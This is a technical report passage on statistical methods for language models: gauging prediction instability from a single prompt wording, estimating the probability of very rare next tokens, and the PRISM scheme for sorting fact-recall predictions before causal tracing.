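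## Estimating instability from a single wording

To measure between-prompt spread, someone has to write a set of paraphrases and check that they keep the meaning. If a model's weights are public, a researcher might avoid this work by running one wording, disturbing the model's internal state slightly and measuring how far the prediction moves. Three papers from 2026 develop versions of this idea using gradients, which measure how fast a probability or its logarithm changes as the numbers inside the model change.

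### Adding noise to the input

Before its first layer, a language model replaces each token of the text with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, add a small random number to every entry of every embedding, in both the question and the model's response. They then recalculate the probability of each token that the model had written. The noise follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.001. After 20 repeats, each token's score is the variance of its log probability:

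```
score(t) = variance over the noisy runs of  log p(token t | noisy embeddings of all earlier tokens)
```

A score of 0.01, for example, means that the log probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it should fall by at least 0.1 in about 16% of noisy runs. For a token with a probability of 0.8, a fall of 0.1 in log probability lowers the probability by about 0.08.

The method is meant to find weak points in a chain of reasoning. In a puzzle about footballers who swap positions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, but she was the right midfielder. In one noisy run, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, and "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. Elsewhere in the response, the model had written "At" with a probability of 0.252, which barely changed with noise, to 0.248. Ranking the two tokens by probability would have flagged "At" rather than the error,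 although "After" or "Now" would have worked equally well in its place.

The score isn't independent of the probability, however. For small noise it is approximately σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If only two tokens are possible, this becomes:

```
score ≈ σ² * (1 - p)² * (squared length of the gradient of the logit difference)
```

A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets 1/2,500 of the score of a token at 0.50, even if noise moves both logit differences by the same amount. A low score may mean only that the probability was already high.

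Wen and colleagues also tried a version without randomness. It calculates the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, moves every embedding entry by 0.0001 in that direction, and records how far each token's log probability falls.

To test both versions, they collected 300 responses with reasoning errors for each combination of model and task. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector agreed with 93.9% of the 180 marks checked. The table shows how often the marked sentence was among the 10% of sentences each method scored as most uncertain. "Weight noise" is TokUR, an earlier method that perturbs the model's weights instead of the embeddings.

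| Model and task | Low token probability | Weight noise | Random embedding noise | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 19% | 27% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 21% | 26% | 33% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 16% | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic | 21% | 27% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, logic | 27% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B, logic | 15% | 25% | 28% | 35% |

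Each figure is uncertain by up to about 6 points either way. Embedding noise clearly beats token probability in most rows, so its score must contain information that the probability doesn't. The lead of embedding noise over the best other method is sometimes negligible. A method that discounts alternative tokens with the same meaning found 31% of Qwen's maths errors. Even the best result in the table missed more than half of the errors.

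On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the chosen direction found 32% of the first errors for gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 26% and 29% for random noise. For each model, the best of the other methods was within 3 points of random noise. The comparison used only 100 responses per model.

The method did poorly on facts. When models wrote biographies of celebrities, the two versions separated true claims from false ones with AUROCs of 58 to 68, while a method that compares repeated samples scored 78 to 89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, in which case disturbing that text won't expose them. This seriously limits the method for anyone who wants to know whether a factual prediction depends on the wording. Wen and colleagues also warn that the scores rank positions within one response and may not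 be comparable between questions, so a fixed cutoff for "unstable" would be hard to justify.

### How much change the final state can take

The Token Constraint Bound, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, needs no noise at all. It uses the list of numbers that leaves the last layer, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. That matrix has one row for each token, called the token's output embedding. The bound estimates how far the final state can move, in any direction, before the list of probabilities changes by more than a chosen amount ε:

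```
m     = sum over tokens j of  p_j * w_j
bound = ε / sqrt( sum over tokens i of  p_i² * |w_i - m|² )
```

Here w_i is the output embedding of token i, m is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings, and the vertical bars denote length. The size of a change in the probabilities is also a length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A larger bound means that the distribution should withstand a larger disturbance.

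If there are only two tokens, and their output embeddings are a distance D apart, the bound is ε / (√2 · p(1 − p) · D), which gives 2.8ε/D at a probability of 0.50 and 14.9ε/D at 0.95. A high probability therefore usually means a high bound. The exception is a token whose output embedding is very far from those of its competitors, because a small change in the final state then changes the logit difference a lot. A prediction at 0.95 is as fragile as one at 0.50 if its competitor is 5.3 times as far away.

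Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example in which a model names cement as the main ingredient of concrete with a probability of 0.95 but a bound of only 1.8. In the values they give for real prompts, the probability and the bound rise together. For five prompts asking whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the leading answer had probabilities of 0.65, 0.73, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.98, and the bounds were 0.68, 1.09, 1.90, 3.94 and 4.47. Changing the geometry alone does affect the bound. Moving the ten strongest competitors' embeddings towards or away from the leader's, while holding the probabilities fixed, changed the bound in the expected direction for 90% of prompts. But that test used artificial embeddings, so it doesn't show how often a real model gives a high probability and a low bound.

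A larger problem with reading the bound as a safety margin for the leading token is that it limits the change in the whole distribution, and a flat distribution can have a high bound. If 100 tokens are equally likely and all lie at distance D from the average, the bound is 10ε/D, compared with 2ε/D for four such tokens. But when 100 tokens are tied, a tiny disturbance is enough to put one ahead. In 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the flatness of the distribution and of −0.40 with the logit difference between the top two tokens. It rose with that difference only in 360 prompts selected for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62. Comparing the bounds of a confident prediction and an uncertain one is therefore misleading.

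The bound also depends on the choice of ε. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, but two sets of probabilities can't be more than √2 apart, so a change of 1 is very large and the bound is useful only as a relative score. A researcher who cares about the most likely token could set ε to the gap between the top two probabilities divided by √2, since no smaller change can reverse their order. For the first Balfour wording, with 0.84 for "Henry" and 0.11 for "Herbert", ε would be about 0.52.

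A high bound doesn't mean an answer is correct. Llama 3.1 8B correctly solved a problem about a man paid for each branch he trims, with a bound of 8.2 at the answer. Adding the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. The model had already written out its reasoning when the bound was calculated, so a high value may show only that the reasoning had determined the answer.

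The most relevant test compared ways of choosing prompts. Prompts chosen for accuracy and a high bound averaged 72% accuracy, against 70% for prompts chosen to maximise the probability of the right answer. Under paraphrases and other small changes, worst-case accuracy was 65% for the first group and 40% for the second. This is encouraging, but the test used one model, and some of the changes replaced or reordered solved examples instead of rewording the question. The test also compared groups of prompts, so it can't show whether the bound predicts how much a particular token's probability varies.

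### From a small disturbance to a real rewording

Noise has no particular direction, but a rewording moves the model's internal state from one definite place to another. Liu and Chu describe that move with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log probability as if it changed in a straight line. If h₀ and h₁ are the internal states after two wordings at some layer, and g is the gradient of the log probability at h₀, then:

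```
log p(t | h₁) - log p(t | h₀)   ≈  g · (h₁ - h₀)
|log p(t | h₁) - log p(t | h₀)| ≤  |g| * |h₁ - h₀|     (approximately)
```

The dot in the first line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so the result depends on direction. The second line, the upper limit from the start of the report, ignores direction and can be far too high. In 3,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the limit would typically be about 50 times the first-order estimate.

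The upper limit can also be too low. In the Balfour example, only the logit of "Henry" changes, from 3 to 2, and the log probability of "Henry" falls by 0.24. With the three logits as the internal state, the straight-line estimate from the first wording is a fall of 0.16, and the upper limit is 0.20. The estimate from the second wording is a difference of 0.33. If the logit falls from 3 to 0 instead, the estimate from the first wording is 0.47 and the true fall is 1.38. At the last step of the network, from logits to log probabilities, a straight line always understates a fall and overstates a rise, because the curve bends downwards.

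Liu and Chu don't report how closely the estimated differences match the real ones, and they acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. Real differences are often large. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the log probability of the right answer differed by an average of 2.49 between two wordings, or a factor of about 12 in probability. A linear approximation is unlikely to be accurate over that range.

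The indirect evidence is mixed. Within a model series, models whose answers switched more often between right and wrong across templates tended to have a higher limit, averaged over layers. Liu and Chu also copied the internal state from a run with one wording into a run with another. The average difference in output fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three-quarters. So the distance between internal states contributes to the difference in output, but a reduction is expected under any account in which the output depends on the internal state.

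One result suggests that the limit is unreliable for comparing tokens. Digits, which were not among the allowed answers, had higher limits than the answer letters but smaller actual differences in log probability. The distance between internal states is no more reliable on its own. Typing errors usually moved the internal state further than synonym replacements did, but this doesn't show that they changed the answer's probability more.

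### Costs and assumptions

| Method | Extra computation for one prediction | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embedding noise | 20 runs | Input embeddings | Tiny random changes resemble a change of wording |
| Chosen direction | One forward run and one backward run | Input embeddings and gradients | The most damaging small change is informative |
| Token Constraint Bound | A sum over the vocabulary | Final state and output embeddings | A rewording could move the final state in any direction |
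| First-order estimate | One backward run, and one forward run for the second wording | Gradients and internal states | The log probability changes in a straight line |
| Paraphrase sampling | One run per wording | Token probabilities | The paraphrases keep the meaning and represent the prompt distribution |

In the test by Wen and colleagues, generating a response took 12.8 seconds on average, the 20 noisy runs took 0.9 seconds, and the chosen-direction version took 0.28 seconds but needed about 3 GB more memory. These savings are relative to generating new responses. Reading one token's probability after 20 paraphrases takes about as much computation as 20 noisy runs, and scoring a fixed response also takes only one run per paraphrase. The main advantage of noise is that nobody has to write or check the paraphrases.

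The researcher has to run the model on the second wording to calculate h₁ for the first-order estimate, and that run also gives the actual probability. The estimate is still useful for explaining an observed difference between the wordings, for instance by locating the layer where it grows.

### Does noise stand in for a change of wording?

None of the three papers compares a token's score under noise with the spread of its probability across paraphrases. Wen and colleagues repeated one maths experiment under three system messages, and random noise found the first wrong step in 38% to 40% of responses each time. The method worked about equally well under each message, but this doesn't show that noise flags the tokens whose probabilities change between messages.

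A prediction with a steep gradient may also be less stable across paraphrases, because it is more sensitive to small changes of most kinds, including those a paraphrase might cause. But a paraphrase can also make the model treat the question differently, and a disturbance of 0.001 may be too small to have that effect. In the earlier Jay-Z example, GPT-3's answer reversed after two of four rewordings, and small changes around the original wording might not have revealed that instability.

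Ordinary rounding noise is an even less promising substitute. In their tests, Fu and colleagues found that its effect on a probability depended largely on how close that probability was to the middle of the range, which the researcher can already see from the probability itself.

A direct test would need only an open model and a set of checked paraphrases:

1. Take 200 questions with 31 wordings each, and choose one wording of each question at random as the starting point.
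2. Measure the standard deviation of the answer's log-odds across the other 30.
3. Calculate the noise score, the Token Constraint Bound and the length of the gradient from the starting wording alone, using several noise levels and converting the noise score to log-odds.
4. Correlate each measure with the spread, among questions whose starting probabilities are similar.
5. Split the 30 wordings into two halves and correlate their spreads, to see how strong a correlation the data could support.

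With 200 questions, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If a measure's correlation came close to the correlation between the two halves, researchers could use the measure to decide which predictions need paraphrasing. They would still need paraphrases to convert its score into a prediction interval. If the measure's correlation disappeared among questions with similar starting probabilities, the measure would add no information beyond the probability itself.

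## Estimating the probability of tokens that almost never appear

A few hundred prompts are enough to estimate most token probabilities. But if a token ranks first on only one prompt in a million, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no such prompt, so it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. These tokens can still matter, because a widely used model may receive millions of prompts a day, and attackers search for the few prompts that trigger a bad output.

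### How often a token ranks first

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. They start from a fully specified distribution of inputs and ask how often a given token t will be the model's most likely next token. If D(x) is the probability of input x, the answer is:

```
P(t) = sum over inputs x of  D(x) * (1 if t has the highest logit after x, else 0)
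```

A token's probability here is the share of prompts, in a very large population, for which the model ranks that token first. The model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt.

P(t) can differ greatly from the average token probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 after every input has an average of 0.01, but it may never rank first, in which case P(t) is zero. If another token has a probability of 0.9 after one input in a million and a billionth after all the others, its average is about 0.9 in a million and P(t) is one in a million. Reading probabilities directly doesn't help much in the second case, because a sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing every input that makes the token likely. The researcher would then report an average of one in a billion with an interval of zero width.

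### What zero hits can rule out

If a token ranks first with probability P, the chance that it never ranks first in n independent inputs is (1 − P)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. For 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.0003. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ends slightly higher, at 0.00037. We can't use this result to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, because both would produce zero hits at least 99% of the time.

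If a model never outputs a token across about 3 million inputs, we can rule out a probability above one in a million with 95% confidence. Estimating the probability P takes far more inputs, because the relative standard error with n inputs is about 1/√(nP). Getting that error down to 10% requires about 100 occurrences of the token, or 100 million inputs if P is one in a million.

### Importance sampling

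Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, in which the token ranks first much more often. It then reweights each hit to correct for the change:

```
P(t) = average over inputs x drawn from Q of  [D(x) / Q(x)] * (1 if t ranks first after x, else 0)
```

Suppose a token ranks first whenever the input contains a certain rare word. The word appears in one in a million inputs under D and in half of the inputs under Q, so each input containing it has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 48 of 100 inputs from Q contain the word, the estimate is 48 × 0.000002/100, or 0.96 in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling from D would need about 100 million inputs to match that.

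The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every possible hit. But a poor choice of Q can make nearly every run wrong. Suppose a second word also puts the token first, and it appears in two inputs in a million under D but only one in a million under Q. The true P is now three in a million. A run of 100 inputs will miss the second word 99.99% of the time and return about one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. In the other 0.01% of runs, a single hit with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to 0.02. These rare overestimates bring the average over all runs up to three in a million.

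Wu and Hilton test two ways of constructing Q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately at each position in the input:

```
Q_i(w) is proportional to  D_i(w) * exp(s_i(w) / T)
```

D_i(w) is the original probability of token w at position i. The score s_i(w) is the average gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much placing w there would raise that logit. T controls the strength of the change. With T = 1, a token whose score is 2 points higher than another's becomes 7.4 times as common relative to it. The scores depend on Q and Q depends on the scores, so the method works in rounds:

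1. Set every score to zero, so that Q equals D.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from Q, calculate the reweighted estimate and average the gradients.
3. Blend these gradients with those from earlier batches to get new scores, and update Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the estimates from all the batches.

ITGIS works best when each token adds separately to the target's logit. It can miss the important inputs if, for example, the logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

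Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead, making Q(x) proportional to D(x) · exp(target logit / T). Sampling from Q directly is impractical because normalizing it would require running the model on every possible input, so MHIS uses a random walk. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to Q. It discards the early steps and reweights the rest. MHIS can account for interactions between tokens, but its estimates depend on the walk being long enough to reach all the important groups of inputs.

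Both methods need to find at least one input that triggers the token. Wu and Hilton describe a model for which this is infeasible. It outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Treating the hash as random still gives the probability of any chosen hash immediately.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the internal states or logits, and calculates how often the token would rank first under that distribution, so it doesn't need to search for inputs that produce the token.

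The simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each input, it records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, then fits a bell curve to these differences. If the target is 10 points behind on average with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be 5 standard deviations above its average to catch up, which has a probability of about 0.3 in a million. If the standard deviation is 2.2, the probability is about 2.7 in a million. A 10% error in the standard deviation can therefore change the answer almost tenfold, even if the bell curve is correct. (The tested version used a similar formula with fitted constants.)

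Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) first "whitens" the model's final internal states, rescaling them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest step from the average state to one that ranks the target token first, and splits each observed state into a part along that direction and a remainder. Combining every such part with every remainder turns n observed states into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion. The estimated probability is the share of these artificial states that rank the target first.

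QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the token ranks first only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large for one input in a thousand. If the parts were independent, the token would rank first for one input in a million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if they are never large together, to one in a thousand, if they always are. QLD also needs both parts to matter about equally. If only one of them determines the result, recombining them adds no information.

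### The 2024 tests

Wu and Hilton tested the four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight artificial input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens, English words and Spanish tokens, and drew each token independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could make about 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

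They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln(r) − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first applied a fitted correction to each method's outputs, replacing x with ax^c + b. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving every token in a distribution the same well-chosen estimate.

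| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and GLD barely improved on a constant estimate. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens, but the ranking varied between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on a word-listing pattern but 2.19 on Spanish tokens, where ITGIS had 1.66.

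Even the best results were imprecise, since a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

### A different winner without the correction

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fitted correction uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the correction replaced those zeros with a reasonable positive number. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

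```
loss = p^(a-2) * integral from p to e of  (t - p) / (t + c)^a  dt
```

Here p is the true probability, e is the estimate, and c is a tiny constant. The parameter a sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At a = 1.5, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m has a loss of about 2√m + 2/√m − 4, whether it is too high or too low. At a = 2, the loss penalizes underestimates more, and the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss when c is zero.

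Their own estimator is Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It breaks one very small probability into a series of larger ones:

1. Whiten the internal states from 65,536 ordinary inputs, and assume that each dimension follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values more often.
2. Take 2,000 of these states and calculate how far the target's logit is above or below its strongest competitor's.
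3. Set a threshold that about 40% of the states pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each state by 900 small random steps guided by the assumed distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target ranks first. Multiply the shares that passed at each level.

With a share of 0.4 per level, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 levels, and one in a billion takes about 23.

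Parulekar and Liu used the same models, input distributions and range of probabilities, and a corrected version of the QLD code. The table shows their average losses (lower is better).

| Method | Equal penalties: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
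| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |

Importance sampling went from best in 2024 to worst in 2026. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2024 scores measure how much information the outputs contain after calibration against known answers, while the 2026 scores measure how accurate the outputs are without calibration. A researcher with a new rare token has only the uncalibrated estimate. The penalty for a zero depends on c, but QLD and GA-AMLS stayed ahead for most of the values of c that Parulekar and Liu tried.

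GA-AMLS performs best or nearly ties for best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. QLD performs best when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Neither is accurate in absolute terms. With equal penalties, a loss of 28 is equivalent to being off by a factor of about 250 on every token. The typical error was smaller, since a few very bad estimates raise the average.

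The advantage of GA-AMLS is also limited to the rarest tokens. In the two- and four-layer models, QLD had the lower loss for tokens with probabilities above about one in 2 million. For the rarest tokens, the reference probabilities are themselves unreliable. A probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, and the 95% interval for four hits runs from about 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion.

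GA-AMLS is also slow. For the two-layer model, it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Covering all 256 tokens for one distribution would take about 29 hours. At the speed of the ITGIS runs, plain sampling could process about 95 million inputs in that time and count hits for every token at once. A token with a probability of one in a million would get about 95 hits, giving an estimate with an error of roughly 10%. GA-AMLS therefore makes sense mainly for much rarer tokens, or when there are only a few target tokens.

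### Whether the estimates come with usable intervals

Intervals based on repeated runs of an estimator would miss the true probability for most tokens. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 test cases. In each setting they tried, the typical standard deviation between runs of GA-AMLS was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which implies a 95% range of about a factor of 1.6 either way. Across tokens, however, the errors had standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000.

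Most of this error probably comes from the assumed distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, GA-AMLS estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for one token with the usual Student-t distribution and for 11 with a normal distribution. Rerunning the method with the same assumption can't reveal this kind of error. Parulekar and Liu, who ran the check, describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

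A researcher could build a more realistic interval by running the estimator on less rare tokens that plain sampling can measure, such as those that rank first on one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 inputs. The spread of the errors would then give a prediction interval for a new token. Even with the smallest standard deviation reported for QLD, 0.6, this interval would extend by a factor of about 15 in each direction. It would also assume that the method is no worse on rarer tokens, but QLD's overestimates grow as tokens become rarer.

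An unbiased method with no assumed distribution can still be too noisy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies random outputs after one fixed prompt. Its method periodically groups partly written responses, continues more of those that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome, and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For one prompt given to a small story-writing model, plain sampling gave an estimated chance of a toxic story of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs, one version of the method averaged 1.29 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2.00 in 100,000. With that much noise, a bell-curve interval from a single run could easily extend below zero. The improvement over plain sampling was modest, since plain sampling with the same number of responses (14,336) would have a standard deviation of about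 2.9 in 100,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling with 1,000 responses gave results close to plain sampling with 10,000 for most of the harmful requests tested. That comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, because the larger sample would usually contain no hits. Both studies keep the prompt fixed, so their intervals cover sampling noise but not variation between prompts.

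### From artificial inputs to real prompts

All the single-token results come from inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, and such inputs barely resemble real prompts. One sample from the English distribution begins "ating. is invent School not found from cm". If each token of a 12-token question has a frequency of one in 1,000, independent draws will produce that question about once in 10³⁶ attempts. An estimate of one in 10 million on these random inputs is therefore almost no help in predicting how often the token would rank first after a sensible question.

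Templates can provide a more realistic distribution without breaking the independence rule. One of Wu and Hilton's distributions already uses a fixed pattern, "A for _ R for _ C for _", with random words in the gaps. A researcher could do the same with a question that has slots for a name, an office and a country, as long as each slot takes one token. With 1,000 options per slot, one template yields a billion inputs. Many would be nonsense, such as a question about an office that the country doesn't have, and the probability estimate would apply only to that template.

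Nobody knows D(x) for prompts that people have actually typed, so researchers can't calculate importance weights. GLD and QLD need only a sample of inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its 2024 work, says both methods could run unchanged on other distributions. But the methods' assumptions might fit real prompts better or worse than random strings, and the published tests don't cover real prompts or models with more than four layers.

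The bound after zero hits assumes only that the prompts are independent random draws from the population of interest. If a token never ranks first on 300,000 randomly chosen user prompts, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that it ranks first on at most about one in 100,000 prompts from that population. The correct bound would be higher if many of the prompts came from a few users or were copies of one another.

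## Sorting predictions by confidence before studying their mechanism

Interpretability studies of factual recall usually start from facts that a model completes correctly and assume that it produces them all in the same way. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, using the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might continue with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, because her name sounds Swedish, or because "Sweden" was slightly more probable than several other countries. A study that pools these cases averages over different mechanisms, and the average may not describe any of them.

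### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that looks for the internal states behind one prediction. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022. For the Lindgren prompt it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the model's internal states and the probability of "Sweden".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Astrid Lindgren", which usually lowers that probability.
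3. In each restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean state, at one token position and one layer.

The recovered probability is called the indirect effect:

```
indirect effect            = P(restored) - P(corrupted)
normalised indirect effect = (P(restored) - P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) - P(corrupted)|
```

Suppose the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.35, and the normalised effect is 0.50. A prediction with probabilities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.045 has the same normalised effect but only a tenth of the raw effect. An average of raw effects therefore mainly reflects the high-probability predictions.

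Each layer of the model has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues traced 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They found that the MLP blocks in the middle layers had a decisive effect at the last token of the subject's name, and concluded that these blocks retrieve the fact.

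### The PRISM recipe

To separate the possible mechanisms, Saynova and colleagues created PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), a method for building datasets. It uses three tests to sort each prediction into one of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Completes a fact? | Confident? | Free of shortcuts? | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word |
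| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | Obscure real subjects |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No | Invented subjects |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well-known real subjects, correct predictions only |

A prediction completes a fact if it is the right type of answer, such as a place name after "was born in". It is confident if it is among the model's three most likely tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and guesswork if it is among them for only one. PRISM discards predictions that reach the top three for two, three or four paraphrases. The paraphrases come from templates for seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work.

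The test for shortcuts uses three filters:

- **Lexical overlap:** the prediction appears in the subject's name. GPT-2 XL, for example, placed the invented "Olre Hellspirit" in "Hell".
- **Name bias:** the prediction is among the ten most likely tokens after "[X] is a common name in the following country:" or the same prompt with "city".
- **Prompt bias:** the prediction is still among the ten most likely tokens when a generic subject, such as "He", "She" or "It", replaces the name.

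Saynova and colleagues also check whether the model could have memorised the fact. Invented subjects can't be in the training data. For real subjects, they use a popularity score based on 2019 Wikipedia page views, with a cutoff of 1,000.

The filters can show that a shortcut was available, but not whether the model used it. A model that has memorised Lindgren's birthplace may also name Sweden when asked where "Astrid Lindgren" is a common name. PRISM would then exclude the prediction from exact fact recall, and also from heuristics recall because Lindgren is a real person. The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. For example, it gave "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer".

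Because models differ in what they have learned, each needs its own dataset. The table gives the number of prompts, with the number of distinct facts in brackets.

| Model | Exact fact recall | Heuristics recall | Guesswork | Generic language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
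| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

### What a count of agreement leaves out

PRISM tests confidence by counting the templates that agree, rather than by computing an interval. A prediction passes if it reaches the top three for at least five templates, so the test is stricter for relations with fewer templates. Place of birth has only five, so a prediction must reach the top three for all of them, while country of origin has 16. If a token had a 30% chance of reaching the top three for each template, independently, it would pass 0.2% of the time with five templates and 55% of the time with 16. SliCK's knowledge categories similarly depend on the number of prompts.

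A Wilson interval for the share of wordings that put the token in the top three would show the difference. It runs from 0.57 to 1 for five out of five, and from 0.14 to 0.56 for five out of 16. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the templates are independent random draws, but some are near-copies, such as "[X] was created in" and "[X], created in".

The count also ignores the probabilities themselves. Here are two invented predictions, each in the top three for all seven citizenship templates:

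| Prediction | Probabilities after the seven templates | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | .92 .88 .95 .90 .93 .89 .91 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| E | .60 .08 .45 .10 .30 .55 .12 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.52 |

PRISM would classify both D and E as confident. The rule based on level and spread would classify D as stable and high, and E as dependent on the wording.

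Saynova and colleagues expect that changing the thresholds slightly would have little effect, since each scenario depends on several tests. But they found that causal tracing gave different results for high-probability and low-probability predictions within the same scenarios. They suggest that their confidence test may need improvement, or that models behave differently at low probabilities. In either case, researchers should also sort predictions by probability, or at least report the probabilities for each group.

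### An audit of CounterFact

The 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues traced come from CounterFact, a dataset that many later studies have reused. Saynova and colleagues checked them for shortcuts and popularity:

| Popularity score | Shortcut detected | No shortcut detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| 1,000 or below | 172 | 193 | 365 |

Heuristics may explain 510 of the predictions, and 365 are unlikely to have been memorised. That leaves 478 of the 1,209 (40%) as candidates for exact fact recall. The other 28 facts appear in neither popularity group. Some of the 478 could still be lucky guesses, because the confidence test needs several prompts per fact and CounterFact has only one. Some of the 510 may also be real recall, for the same reason as in the Lindgren example.

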